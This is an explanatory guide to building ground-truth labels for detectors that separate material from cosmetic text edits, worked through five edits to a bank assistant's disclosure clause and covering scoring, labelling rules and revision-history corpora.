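# Building ground truth for detectors that separate material from cosmetic changes in text

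## What a divergence detector decides and what it is tested against

A divergence detector is any method that takes two texts and reports whether, or how far, they differ in meaning. Lawyers do this by hand when they compare two drafts of a contract, as do translators when they check that a French page still matches its English original. Engineers do a similar task when they check a language model's output against the rules written for it.

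A material change alters what a text means, requires or permits, while a cosmetic change alters only its wording, order or format. Which label an edit gets depends on the labelling standard, which consists of the rule for judging edits, the people who judge them and the method for combining their judgments. Professions define "material" differently, so the same edit can be material under one standard and cosmetic under another.

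To test a detector, researchers collect pairs of texts, decide whether the change in each pair is material, and compare the detector's answers with those decisions. The decisions are called reference labels, gold labels, or ground truth.

### Why a textual diff is not enough

Programmers compare files with a tool called diff, which lists the words or lines that one version has and the other lacks. Its output gives the place and the size of a change and nothing about its meaning. Take a clause from an imagined specification for a bank's telephone assistant:

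> The assistant must not disclose an account balance unless the caller has verified their identity within the last 30 minutes.

Adding a comma after "balance" and changing 30 to 60 are both one-character edits, and a diff displays them in the same way. But the second edit lets the assistant read out balances based on an identity check twice as old.

The size of a diff is a poor guide to material change in longer documents too. *Re3* (2024), a study of how authors revise documents, compared the share of sentences that authors edited (18.45% on average) with the share in which they changed a fact or a claim (11.18%). Documents with a high share of edited sentences often had a low share of changed facts or claims, because their authors were mostly polishing the language. A diff also doesn't reliably show what the editor did. Software finds the shortest sequence of edits that turns one text into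 the other, but the human editor may have made different edits, as *Tracking Amendments to Legislation and Other Political Texts* (2016) points out. In an example from *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), an author replaced "went on to conduct" with "performed", and string matching recorded the deletion of a phrase without linking "conduct" to "performed".

This matters for language models because the rules for them are written in documents. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution for its Claude models, and Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested models against both in *BMMS*. They extracted 1,003 candidate obligations from eleven public documents, restated each as a short rule, and used 397 of the rules to write test prompts. Their compliance score gives a rule a weight of 5.0 if its source sentence contains "must" and 1.5 if it contains "should", so changing one word in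 the source can cut a rule's weight by 70%.

Their restatements also tended to lose qualifying clauses. One rule kept a directive about handling instructions from other AI agents but lost the clause that allows the model not to follow them. If the bank's clause similarly lost everything from "unless" onwards, it would become an unconditional ban, and an assistant that correctly reads a balance to a verified caller would count as violating it.

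### Five edits to one clause

Even among five edits to the bank's clause, some are hard to classify as material or cosmetic. The right-hand column gives the minimum number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed for each edit.

| Name | Before | After | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour edit | 30 minutes | half an hour | 3 |
| Sixty-minute edit | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| "Should" edit | must not | should not | 1 |
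| "Share" edit | disclose | share | 1 |
| Passive edit | the caller has verified their identity | the caller's identity has been verified | 5 |

Almost anyone would call the half-hour edit cosmetic and the sixty-minute edit material, but counting word edits ranks the half-hour edit as the larger change.

The other three are open to argument. Under the weights that Rhodes and Singer use, the "should" edit turns a hard constraint into a soft one, but a new employee who read "should not" in a list of instructions might well take it as an order. "Share" and "disclose" are near-synonyms, but if a caller guesses a figure and the assistant confirms it, the assistant has disclosed the balance, and it is less clear that it has shared it. The passive edit removes the requirement that the caller do the verifying, though it looks like a change of style. Somebody or something else could do it instead,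 such as a telephone system that recognises the caller's voice without asking for anything.

### Kinds of detector

The column of word edits is itself the output of a simple detector, edit distance, which counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions of words or characters needed to turn one text into the other.

To compare texts by embedding similarity, a detector uses an encoder model to convert each text, or each word in its context, into a vector (a list of numbers). It then measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction (their cosine similarity). Vamvas and Sennrich (2023), in *Towards Unsupervised Recognition of Token-level Semantic Differences in Related Documents*, describe the goal as a "semantic diff". Their most accurate method gives each word a difference score of 1 minus its highest cosine similarity to any word in the other text, so a word without a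 close counterpart gets a high score.

An entailment model estimates whether one passage follows from another. A detector can run it in both directions and report a difference if either direction fails. The sixty-minute edit should fail in only one direction. A caller who has not verified within 60 minutes has not verified within 30 either, so the original clause entails the revised one, but not vice versa.

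A language-model judge is a general-purpose model that receives both texts and a question, such as whether they mean the same thing, and returns a verdict or a score.

A structured parser breaks each text into fields and compares the fields by rule. For the bank's clause, the fields might be actor, duty, action, condition and time limit. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes a simpler, related check that compares the numbers, equations and citations in a paragraph before and after an edit. Such a check would catch the sixty-minute edit, wrongly flag the half-hour edit because the figure 30 is gone, and miss the "should" edit. The paper acknowledges that checks of this type "cannot detect all semantic changes" and adds semantic judgments and human sampling.

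Different kinds of detectors can judge the same edits quite differently. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, built a tool that applies small edits to prompts, most of them designed to preserve meaning, and had a language-model judge (Llama-3.3-70B) compare 313 pairs of texts. Tran then correlated the judge's rate of "same meaning" verdicts with two measures that need less compute. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation was 0.57 for embedding similarity and −0.37 for edit distance. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the judge, which seems a little strong for −0.37, though the link is certainly weak. Because the judge is itself a detector, these figures show which methods tend to agree with it, and it may be wrong. For example, it gave a "same meaning" verdict to a pair in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France".

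### Scoring a detector

Most scores start from four counts, with material changes as the thing to find. A true positive is a material edit that the detector flags, and a false positive is a cosmetic edit that it flags. A false negative is a material edit that it lets pass, and a true negative is a cosmetic edit that it lets pass. Four measures follow:

- precision = true positives / all edits that the detector flags
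- recall = true positives / all edits that the reference labels mark as material
- accuracy = (true positives + true negatives) / all edits
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector flags three of the five edits (sixty-minute, "should" and "share"), and an annotator, Anna, has labelled sixty-minute, "should" and passive as material. The detector has two true positives, one false positive ("share"), one false negative (passive) and one true negative (half-hour). Its precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3, and its accuracy is 3/5.

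Accuracy is misleading when material edits are rare. In a set of 100 edits with 5 material ones, a detector that labels every edit "cosmetic" is 95% accurate but has zero recall. The right balance between precision and recall depends on how the detector is used. A reviewer who has to read every flagged edit will care about precision, while a bank that wants to catch every loosened rule will accept false alarms for higher recall.

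A further measure applies to the people or models who supply the labels. Two annotators who both call nearly everything cosmetic will agree most of the time even if neither reads the texts with care. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this, and many of its versions share the form that Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, set out:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

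Observed agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. Expected agreement is the share on which they would match by chance if each assigned labels at some assumed rate, regardless of the item. The numerator of the fraction is the agreement they achieved beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number.

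Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had three language models check 5,000 responses against the OpenAI Model Spec. Pairs of judges agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, or 72% on average. But the judges flagged about 40% of responses as problematic, and two judges who flagged 40% at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). The formula gives (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.42, so the judges achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Zhang and colleagues report the same value for Fleiss' kappa, a common coefficient of this form.

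The expected agreement is calculated from a model of how annotators would behave if they were guessing, and Menzner and Leidner stress that different models correspond to different questions. With expected agreement fixed at one half, the same judges score just under 0.45. The choice of model matters little here because the judges flagged a middling share of responses, but it matters much more when one label is rare. A high score does not prove that the labels are right, since annotators can make the same mistake.

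### When the label may be the error

Precision, recall, accuracy and F1 are all calculated as if the reference labels were correct. Suppose a second annotator, Ben, labels the five edits. He considers the passive edit stylistic and thinks "share" is narrower than "disclose", so he labels the sixty-minute, "should" and "share" edits as material. The detector matches all five of his labels. Its F1 rises from 0.67 to 1.00 with no change to the detector, and either set of labels is defensible.

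When a detector and an annotator disagree about an edit, the F1 score doesn't show which of them misread it. Researchers often use F1 to measure agreement between two people who mark spans of text, as James (2026) describes in *Counting on Consensus*. They treat one person's labels as the gold standard and the other's as predictions. Reversing those roles swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

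Vamvas and Sennrich took their test data from an older collection in which opposites such as "higher" and "lower" counted as similar, and relabelled such pairs as differences. Highlighting those words would have lowered a detector's score under the old labels but raised it under the new ones.

Rhodes and Singer had a domain expert compare extracted rules with their source passages, and the expert judged 53 of 56 (95%) faithful. Two of the three unfaithful rules distorted the modal verb. The expert also marked several rules as faithful while noting that they were missing a qualifying clause. If losing a qualifier counts as a material change, as the flat ban on disclosing balances suggests it should, the 95% fidelity rate is too high.

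Checks of output against a specification have the same problem. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) audited 16 models with language-model judges and acknowledge that the task has no objective ground truth. Under one statement in the OpenAI specification, the assistant should help prevent imminent harm, and also disclaim expertise and give only generic advice. The judges marked models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR. Ahmed and colleagues think the judges followed the narrow wording and missed its spirit. A literal reader could reply that the judges were right and the statement is badly drafted. When Zhang and colleagues read through their judges' disagreements, they similarly found that most came from different interpretations of the specification and few from oversight.

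One response is to have a language model review each failure that a program flags. In the pipeline in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026), the reviewing model decides whether the failure is fair or an artefact of the checker, for instance because the checker enforced a requirement that the model under test never saw. This probably removes some bad labels, but the reviewing model's verdict is one more judgment. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, treats results that code can verify as facts and scores from language-model judges as estimates, which no blinded human rating has yet confirmed. For edits to a text, code can check whether 30 became 60 but not whether "share" means "disclose".

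Human labels also need checking, usually against more human labels. For *SwissGov-RSD*, Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) paid students to mark differences in meaning between language versions of Swiss government web pages, with two annotators for each language pair. One set of English–German annotations looked poor in an early quality check, so a new annotator redid it. The correlation between the two annotators' labels rose from 9.4 to 56.1, on a scale with a maximum of 100. If the original set had been kept, detectors would probably have scored worse on those documents, and the scores would not have shown that the labels were the cause.

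## Writing the rule for what counts as material

Anna and Ben had no written rule, so each had to decide what "material" meant before labelling the five edits. Researchers, courts and standards bodies use four kinds of rule, based on whether both versions are true in the same situations, what type of revision the editor made, whether the change matters to a reader's decision, or whether it changes which behaviour complies with the text.

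### Truth conditions

Under a truth-conditional rule, an edit is cosmetic if each version entails the other, meaning no situation could make one true and the other false. The rule comes from truth-conditional semantics, an approach in linguistics and philosophy that explains a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it would be true. A detector that runs an entailment model in both directions applies the same rule.

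Annotators need strict instructions to judge entailment, because people readily accept a conclusion that is merely likely. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of language models in legal reasoning, includes a guideline for judging whether a contract clause (the premise) supports a further statement (the hypothesis). Annotators choose "entailment" only if the premise guarantees the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. To use this guideline on an edit, an annotator would apply it twice, with each version as the premise once, and call the edit cosmetic only if the answer was "entailment" both times.

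This test is so strict that one conceivable exception makes an edit material, and many ordinary synonym swaps therefore fail it. The rule is also hard to apply to instructions, which are neither true nor false. Annotators would have to read the bank's clause as a statement about what the bank forbids.

### Type of revision

*Analyzing Revision* (Lester Faigley and Stephen Witte, 1981) sorts revisions by whether they add or remove information. Surface changes do neither, and consist of formal changes (such as spelling, tense, punctuation and format) and paraphrases. Text-base changes add or delete content, and belong to the "macrostructure" if they would change a summary of the text and to the "microstructure" if not. Faigley and Witte used the scheme to compare six inexperienced student writers, six advanced students and six expert adults, and found that the inexperienced students made mostly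 surface changes.

Annotators can apply the scheme without working out every consequence of an edit, but its list of types sometimes conflicts with its definitions. Faigley and Witte list modality, which covers "must" and "should", as a formal change, alongside tense and number. That may do little harm in a student essay, but in a specification, changing "must" to "should" can remove a requirement. This seems to conflict with their definition of surface changes as ones that remove no information.

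Many later schemes label the editor's purpose, known as the edit intention. *Making Revisions Understandable* traces how researchers built these schemes by merging, splitting and renaming the categories of earlier ones, including Faigley and Witte's. In a common simplified version, fluency and formatting edits count as surface changes, while elaboration, verification and simplification count as changes to meaning.

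However, an editor's purpose is weak evidence about whether the meaning changed. Simplification includes removing redundancy, which can leave the meaning intact, while an editor who only wanted smoother prose could easily have made the passive edit to the bank's clause. Some categories are also poorly defined. The survey found one scheme with a "Style and Readability" category that had no definition or example, and it criticises categories such as "Copy-Editing" as too broad. Two annotators could agree to use such a category and still mean different things by it.

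### Consequence for a reader's decision

US securities law has a test of materiality that depends on the reader. It comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of the voting shares in TSC Industries, and in 1969 the two companies asked shareholders to approve a deal that would exchange TSC shares for National securities. Northway, a TSC shareholder, sued because the companies' joint statement had left out facts about National's control of TSC and about the terms of the deal.

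The appeals court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court rejected this threshold as too low, partly because companies afraid of being sued could bury shareholders in trivial information. The test it adopted instead requires a "substantial likelihood" that the missing fact would seem important to a reasonable shareholder who is deciding how to vote. The fact doesn't have to change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

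Under the "total mix" standard, the same omission can matter in one document and not in another. The statement to TSC's shareholders omitted that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it disclosed National's 34% stake and that five of TSC's ten directors, including that president, were National's nominees. Given these disclosures, the Court could not say that the missing fact was so important that reasonable people would have to agree it mattered.

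Under this test, an edit would be material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable reader would consider the difference important in making a particular decision. The guideline therefore has to name the reader and the decision, and even then the answer may be uncertain. Holders of one class of TSC shares would have calculated a 27% premium from the prices in the statement. The premium was 19% when calculated with earlier share prices and an investment bank's lower valuation of part of the payment. A truth-conditional rule would immediately classify a change from 27% to 19% as material, but the Supreme Court left the judge or jury weighing the evidence to decide whether the difference was material.

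### Effect on obligations or conformance

Contracts, technical standards and specifications for AI models are written to set requirements. For such texts, a rule can define an edit as material if some behaviour that complied before the edit no longer complies after it. Standards bodies use tests of this kind to classify their corrections, because a correction might make existing products non-compliant.

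This one-way version would miss edits that loosen the bank's requirements. An assistant that discloses balances only within 30 minutes of an identity check also complies with a 60-minute limit, so the change from 30 to 60 minutes would count as cosmetic. To catch such edits, the rule must also cover behaviour that used to be a violation and now complies, such as reading out a balance 45 minutes after the check.

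Even the two-way version doesn't cover text that sets no requirement. Suppose the bank's specification explains that the clause followed a fraud in 2019, and an editor changes the year to 2021. The statement may now be false, but the same behaviours comply as before. Annotators must also imagine the relevant behaviour, and one who doesn't think of voice recognition will probably label the passive edit cosmetic.

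### The five edits under each rule

In the table below, the reader is a compliance officer deciding whether to approve the new version of the clause. Callers to this bank identify themselves with a passcode, and the bank has no voice recognition. M stands for material and C for cosmetic.

| Edit | Truth conditions | Type of revision | Reader's decision | Conformance, one-way | Conformance, two-way |
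|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hour | C | C | C | C | C |
| Sixty-minute | M | M | M | C | M |
| "Should" | M | C | M | C | M |
| "Share" | M | C | C | C | M |
| Passive | M | C | C | C | M |
| Number material | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The half-hour edit is cosmetic under every rule, because the two expressions pick out the same length of time.

The sixty-minute edit changes the content of the clause and would interest any compliance officer. One-way conformance is the only rule that misses it. That rule also misses the other three edits that change anything, because all four make the clause looser.

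Whether the "should" edit is material depends on how the specification uses the word. If "should" marks a recommendation, an assistant that departs from it for a good reason has not broken the rule, so the edit is material under truth conditions and two-way conformance. The compliance officer would almost certainly want to know that a ban had become a recommendation. An annotator who follows Faigley and Witte's list would still classify the edit as a change in modality and call it cosmetic.

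The "share" edit is material under truth conditions if Ben is right that sharing is narrower than disclosing. An assistant that confirms a caller's guess would then break the original clause but not the revised one, so the edit would also be material under two-way conformance. Classified by type, the edit is a paraphrase because it replaces a word with a near-synonym. The compliance officer might consider it important, but the Supreme Court rejected "might" as the threshold for materiality.

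The passive edit is also a paraphrase by edit type. The caller no longer has to do the verifying, so the two versions differ in their truth conditions and in which actions comply with them. The edit probably wouldn't affect the officer's decision at a bank where callers have to enter a passcode anyway. If the bank bought a voice-recognition system next year, the label for the edit's effect on that decision could change without any further edit to the text.

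Truth conditions and two-way conformance give the same labels here because the whole clause is a requirement. They would give different labels to a change in the year of the fraud. Under either rule, Anna and Ben each missed one material edit, Anna the change to "share" and Ben the change to the passive.

### Choosing the unit and the context

In addition to the family, a written guideline must specify the unit of judgment, the context annotators see, how to treat added or omitted detail, how to treat emphasis and strength, the scale, and the default when an annotator is in doubt.

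The unit can be a word or phrase, a sentence, or a whole document. Larger units raise the base rate (the share of items that are material), because a single material edit usually makes the whole unit material. If 5% of edits are material and material edits occur independently, about 64% of documents with 20 edits will contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Larger units also mix different kinds of edits. *Making Revisions Understandable* notes that coarse segments can combine several revising goals, and that researchers typically assign one intention to a revised sentence but allow several for a paragraph or document.

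Smaller units, by contrast, can make a cosmetic change look material. If an editor moves the bank's "unless" condition into a separate sentence, an annotator who judges one sentence at a time will see a condition disappear and a new sentence appear, even though the document as a whole may still mean the same thing.

How much context annotators need depends partly on the unit of text they label. *Know Your Limits* restricts them to the premise and forbids them to assume legal knowledge or common business practices. This makes a label's source easier to identify, but annotators can't resolve anything that depends on the rest of the contract.

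*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) includes a guideline for checking contradictions that a language model had planted in contracts. Its examples show why wider context matters. In one, Section 2 defines "Net Revenue" as gross revenue minus operating expenses, but the royalty clause in Section 7 uses the same term for gross revenue alone. An annotator who sees only one of these sections can't find the conflict. In another, one section refers to "the Effective Date" and another to "the Commencement Date", and only the context shows that both mean the same day. For contradictions within a contract, Roy Choudhury and colleagues give evaluators the full section that the altered text is supposed to contradict. This helps evaluators check a suspected conflict, but it also shows them where the conflict should be, which a real reviewer would not be told.

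### Added detail, emphasis and strength

Adding a detail usually makes a text more specific. *Making Revisions Understandable* gives the example of "She died from an illness" becoming "She died in 1949 from an illness". The longer sentence entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't entail the longer, so the edit is material under a rule based on truth conditions. It is also a text-base change under Faigley and Witte's scheme, though it probably wouldn't change a summary of the text. Whether readers would care about the date depends on who they are, since a historian might and a child learning English might not.

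Roy Choudhury and colleagues treat the addition or removal of "non-essential details" as minor if it leaves legal obligations unaffected. This works only if annotators agree on what is essential. A more precise instruction would have annotators check whether any requirement depends on the detail. They would also check whether the detail appears elsewhere in the document, as the Supreme Court did with the chairman of TSC's board.

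The rule for changes in strength needs a list of the words that express strength. *Know Your Limits* maps "shall" and "must" to obligation, "may" to permission, "shall not" and "may not" to prohibition, and "only if" to a conditional constraint. A guideline for the bank's clause would also need an entry for "should", since one of the five labels depends on that word.

The rule needs to say how much weakening makes a change material, because a list of words doesn't settle that. Under Roy Choudhury and colleagues' rule, evaluators answer YES if an edit creates a strong contradiction with the law or with another part of the contract, and NO otherwise. They answer YES when a promise of overtime pay at 1.5 times the regular rate becomes overtime pay that employees "may receive" at management's discretion, because the new clause violates federal labour law. They answer NO when a promise to comply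 with employment laws becomes a promise to "make reasonable efforts" to comply, because the commitment is weaker but not clearly unlawful.

The second answer works for finding contradictions but would be wrong for finding material changes, because the company now owes less than it did. The boundary is also hard to apply consistently. In one of the dataset's examples, a requirement to get a celebrity's written approval became something the company "should aim to obtain", and a fixed deadline became a vague one. The language model that screened the dataset answered YES and cited a statute on false endorsement, even though this edit, like the one about employment laws, loosens a duty without requiring anybody to break the law.

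An editor can change a text's emphasis without changing any words, for instance by moving a warning from the first page to an appendix. The move doesn't affect truth conditions or conformance, and classified by type, it is a change of format or order. It could still be material under a reader-based rule if people are likely to miss the warning there. A guideline should therefore state whether position and typography count, or annotators will decide for themselves.

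### Choosing the scale and the default

Annotators can label an edit as material or cosmetic, or they can grade it on an ordered scale from no change in meaning to a severe one. Faigley and Witte's scheme, which runs from surface changes to microstructure to macrostructure changes, can serve as a rough graded scale. Roy Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that their YES/NO decision simplifies legal risk and suggest that later studies look at degrees of risk. Researchers can turn graded labels into binary ones by choosing a cut-off, but they can't recover grades from binary labels. However, each step on a graded scale needs its own definition and examples, and two annotators who agree that an edit is material may still disagree about its grade.

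Roy Choudhury and colleagues instruct evaluators to "Default to NO" in doubtful cases and to prefer false negatives to false positives. Their criteria already favor NO, since a YES requires a clear, strong and significant contradiction in text that reads naturally, while any one of five defects is enough for a NO.

A default like this changes the base rate of material edits. Suppose that of 100 edits, 20 are clearly material, 60 are clearly cosmetic and 20 are doubtful. If annotators label the doubtful ones cosmetic, the base rate is 20%. If they label them material, it is 40%. If the researchers discard them, it is 25% (20 out of 80). The choice changes the test a detector faces, and a later section measures the effect on its score.

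The size of the shift depends on how many doubtful cases reach the annotators. In CLAUSE, the human evaluators upheld 98.58% of the contradictions they reviewed, so the default can have changed fewer than 1.5% of them to NO. A language model had already removed the edits it rated as weak, so the evaluators probably saw few borderline ones. The same instruction could have a much larger effect on unfiltered edits.

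Under this guideline, evaluators also label contradictions NO when they are arguable, depend on particular facts, or contain clumsy language, so a NO doesn't always mean the edit is cosmetic. Anyone who reused the rejected edits as cosmetic examples would mislabel some of them.

The Supreme Court chose the opposite default, saying that doubts about the importance of omitted information should be resolved in favour of shareholders, because the law exists to protect them and management controls the statement's contents. Roy Choudhury and colleagues wanted a clean set of examples, so for them wrongly including an edit was the worse mistake. A bank worried about leaked balances is closer to the shareholders' position and would want its annotators to label doubtful edits material.

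In *Know Your Limits*, annotators label an uncertain example "neutral", highlight its row in red and write down their reasoning. Uncertain examples still get a default label, but researchers can find and count them later.

### Piloting the rule and splitting the question

In a pilot round, several annotators apply a draft guideline to the same small set of edits before the main work begins. Roy Choudhury and colleagues had all their evaluators judge 100 edits independently, then discuss them as a group to agree on how to read the criteria. During the main work, a whole category was to be reviewed if evaluators repeatedly split two to one on its edits.

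A pilot on the bank's clause would quickly reveal gaps. Suppose Anna and Ben label the five edits again, this time using the two-way conformance rule. Ben labels the passive edit cosmetic because the bank has no voice recognition, while Anna counts any behaviour the wording allows. The draft leaves open whether "some behaviour" includes behaviour that is impossible with the bank's current equipment, so the rule needs a new sentence to settle this. They also disagree about "share" because Anna didn't think of a caller who guesses the balance, which calls for a worked example.

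Discussion can also raise agreement without improving the guideline, if Anna and Ben just learn each other's habits. A fairer test of the revised guideline is to have someone who missed the discussion apply it to edits that nobody has discussed.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one question contains several. Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026), in *Beyond frequency measures*, met this problem when they asked experts which scientific terms had changed in meaning over a decade or more. Experts first classified each term as outside the field, inside it with a stable meaning, or inside it with a changed meaning. For a second round on terms from language processing, Liu and colleagues replaced this with three yes/no questions: whether the term belonged to the field, whether it was related to a trend, and whether its meaning had shifted. Experts could also mark how certain they were and attach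 standard notes to ambiguous cases.

Agreement in the second round was still low. Pairs of experts gave the same label to 56% of terms on average, with a mean kappa of 0.31. Liu and colleagues have no comparable figure for several experts using the original question, so their results don't show whether the split helped. They also asked about terms rather than edits, and edits may be easier or harder to judge.

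The case for splitting is mainly that it shows where annotators part ways. For the bank's clause, "Is this edit material?" could become four questions:

- Is there a call in which the assistant could disclose the balance under one version but not the other?
- Does the edit turn a requirement into a recommendation, or the reverse?
- Does it change who has to act?
- Would the compliance officer need to know about it before approving the new version?

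A separate instruction specifies which answers make an edit material. Anna and Ben might both answer yes to the third question for the passive edit and still disagree about whether that makes the edit material. That disagreement would be about the bank's policy, which the bank can settle without asking either of them to reread the clause. If the bank later changes its policy, researchers can recompute the labels from the stored answers.

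## Collecting real edits from document revision histories

Many documents come with a record of edits to which a labelling rule can be applied. A natural edit is one that somebody made to a real document for their own reasons, rather than one a researcher made for a test. Wikipedia stores every saved version of an article, the preprint repository arXiv keeps each submitted version of a paper, and the Internet Archive holds dated copies of web pages. Some editors also label their changes, which the next section covers, but most histories contain only the text of each version.

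To build a test set from a document's revision history, researchers choose a source, pair the versions, align their sentences, extract the edits, remove noise, group the edits that belong together and send them to annotators. *Making Revisions Understandable* warns that mistakes in the early steps carry through to the labels. For example, an annotator who sees the wrong pair of sentences can produce a useless label even when following the guideline perfectly.

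### Choosing a source and pairing the versions

What counts as a version depends on the source. Wikipedia stores one whenever an editor saves the page, so a slip and its correction a minute later both survive. arXiv stores only the versions that authors choose to submit, so the drafts in between never appear. For web pages, a version exists only if the Internet Archive copied the page. Amos, Acar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Policies over Time*, searched 5.2 million archived home pages for privacy policies and downloaded one for 24% of them. Their hand checks suggest that software flaws made them miss policies for only about 2% of the home pages. In most other cases where they didn't get a policy, the home page had no link to one, the site wasn't in English, or the archive had no copy.

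The next choice is which versions to compare. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (Du, Raheja and colleagues, 2022) pairs each version with the next. This keeps successive edits separate but includes changes that somebody soon reversed. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014) pairs the first version of a paper with the last, and covers about 23,000 papers from 2011 whose text had changed. This removes the reversals but merges the remaining edits. If the bank raised its time limit from 30 minutes to 60 and later lowered it to 45, annotators would judge a change from 30 to 45 that nobody made.

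A third option is to pick versions on either side of an event. Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues (2020), in *The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR*, studied how companies rewrote their privacy policies for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. For each policy, the researchers found the month closest to that date in which the text changed substantially. They paired a stable version from before that change with the most recent version available. Such a pair also contains any later edits, including those unrelated to the law.

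### Aligning sentences

Software splits each version into sentences and then looks for each sentence's counterpart in the other version. *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* scores two sentences by the longest sequence of words that they share in the same order, with other words allowed in between. Rare words count for more than common ones:

similarity = weight of the longest shared word sequence / weight of the heavier sentence

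If all words weigh the same, the bank's 20-word clause and its sixty-minute version score 0.95, because they share 19 words in order. If an editor instead moves the condition to the front, so that the clause begins "Unless the caller has verified", every word is still there, but the longest shared sequence is the 12-word condition and the score falls to 0.60. Software that aligns this way is therefore more likely to miss the cosmetic edit than the material one.

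When sentence alignment fails to match an old sentence to its revised version, the old sentence looks like a deletion and the new one like an addition. The same happens when an editor moves a paragraph. An annotator who sees only the deletion will probably label it material.

Newer methods align sentences by embedding similarity, which handles paraphrase better but can bias a test of detectors. If the software keeps only pairs whose embeddings are close, the test set will leave out the paraphrases this method misses, and the test will overstate the accuracy of a detector that uses similar embeddings.

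Sentences don't always match one to one between revisions. *Making Revisions Understandable* discusses a passage about the Mariinsky Theatre that grew from three sentences to four because an editor split the second in two. Software that allows only one counterpart per sentence would report one of the halves as new content.

In long documents, comparing every sentence with every other takes too much time. For long Wikipedia articles, Faruqui, Pavlick and colleagues (2018), in *WikiAtomicEdits*, compared each sentence only with those up to five positions away in the next version. If somebody adds six sentences at the top of an article, every sentence below moves out of range of its counterpart, and the software misses any edits to them. Faruqui and colleagues accepted such losses because they wanted the edits they kept to be real.

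People can correct the alignment by hand if the set is small enough. For the dataset in *Re3*, which covers 314 revised scientific papers, software proposed matches with 95% accuracy and annotators corrected them. The annotators agreed perfectly on the final alignment, probably in part because they all started from the same proposals.

### Extracting the edits and removing noise

Software marks the words that differ within each pair of matched sentences. These differences are often too small to judge individually. The passive edit to the bank's clause, for example, takes five insertions, deletions and substitutions, none of which means much without the others. Researchers therefore merge neighbouring differences into phrases. *Re3* did this using the sentences' grammatical structure, and extracted 2,676 edits from 1,453 revised sentences, or nearly two per sentence.

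Some edits collected from revision histories are unsuitable for testing. Faruqui and colleagues found spam or malformed English in 7 of 100 Wikipedia insertions and 16 of 100 deletions. Deletions are probably worse because editors tend to delete what vandals or careless writers have added. In another sample of 100 insertions, they classed 13 as spam, vandalism or other mistakes, so the amount of noise is uncertain.

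A revert restores an earlier version of a page, so it reverses the edit before it. If a dataset includes both, it counts the same change twice. Vandalism can be a material change, such as when someone alters the date of a battle, and a detector ought to catch it. Researchers should keep vandalism in the dataset if they are testing a detector of tampering, but remove it if they are studying ordinary editing.

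Archived web pages have their own noise. Amos and colleagues stripped out menus and footers, which can change while the policy stays the same. They also removed 24,289 copies from expired domains, where a company that holds unused addresses had posted its own policy. Comparing that policy with the original site's would falsely show a complete rewrite.

### Grouping edits and sending them to annotators

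One revision can mix several kinds of change. Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues (2022), in *ArgRewrite V.2*, collected student essays on self-driving cars and labelled the purpose of each revision. In one essay, the writer turned a sentence about the "advantages and disadvantages" of such cars into the first half of a longer sentence, and added that they were not "on the bandwagon". An annotator who labels this revision phrase by phrase records a change of wording (a new "While"), a change of punctuation and a new claim, but one who labels the whole sentence records only the new claim, so the two cosmetic edits are missing from the data.

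Kashefi and colleagues' guideline allowed only one purpose per revision, so they discarded revisions to which annotators had given more than one. This affected only 54 of about 3,300 sentences, but a detector in ordinary use will have to handle mixed edits, so a test set without them is slightly too easy.

An editor may also need several edits to make one change. Suppose the bank's specification repeats the 30-minute limit in a worked example, and an editor updates both places. An annotator who sees only the first edit may conclude that the document now contradicts itself. Grouping edits that an editor saved together, or that change the same term or number, reduces this risk.

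The annotators then receive each edit with as much context as the guideline calls for. Storing each edit's source also helps, because anyone who doubts a label can look up the surrounding text. Du and colleagues recorded the document, version and exact position of each edit. They also released all three annotators' labels alongside the majority label, as *Re3* did, so later researchers can recompute the labels under a different rule for combining judgments.

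### Who labelled the main corpora

The table lists the corpora that researchers use most, with the label in each that is closest to "material". The rows for Daxenberger and Gurevych, Yang and colleagues, and NewsEdits follow *Making Revisions Understandable*, and the row for arXivEdits combines figures from that paper and *Re3*. Neither paper gives agreement figures for these four corpora, so the table shows dashes there.

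| Corpus | Source | Size | Closest label to "material" | Labelled by | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daxenberger and Gurevych (2012, 2013) | Wikipedia | 2,000 sentence pairs | Text-base change | Human annotators | – |
| Yang and colleagues (2017) | Wikipedia | 5,700 sentence pairs | Several intentions, such as elaboration | Trained annotators | – |
| WikiAtomicEdits, by Faruqui and colleagues | Wikipedia, 8 languages | 43 million insertions and deletions | None for the full set | Its authors, for a sample of 100 | – |
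| ArgRewrite V.2, by Kashefi and colleagues | Student essays | 3,238 sentence revisions and 2,596 phrase revisions | Content revision | Three experts | Kappa 0.71 (sentences), 0.92 (phrases) |
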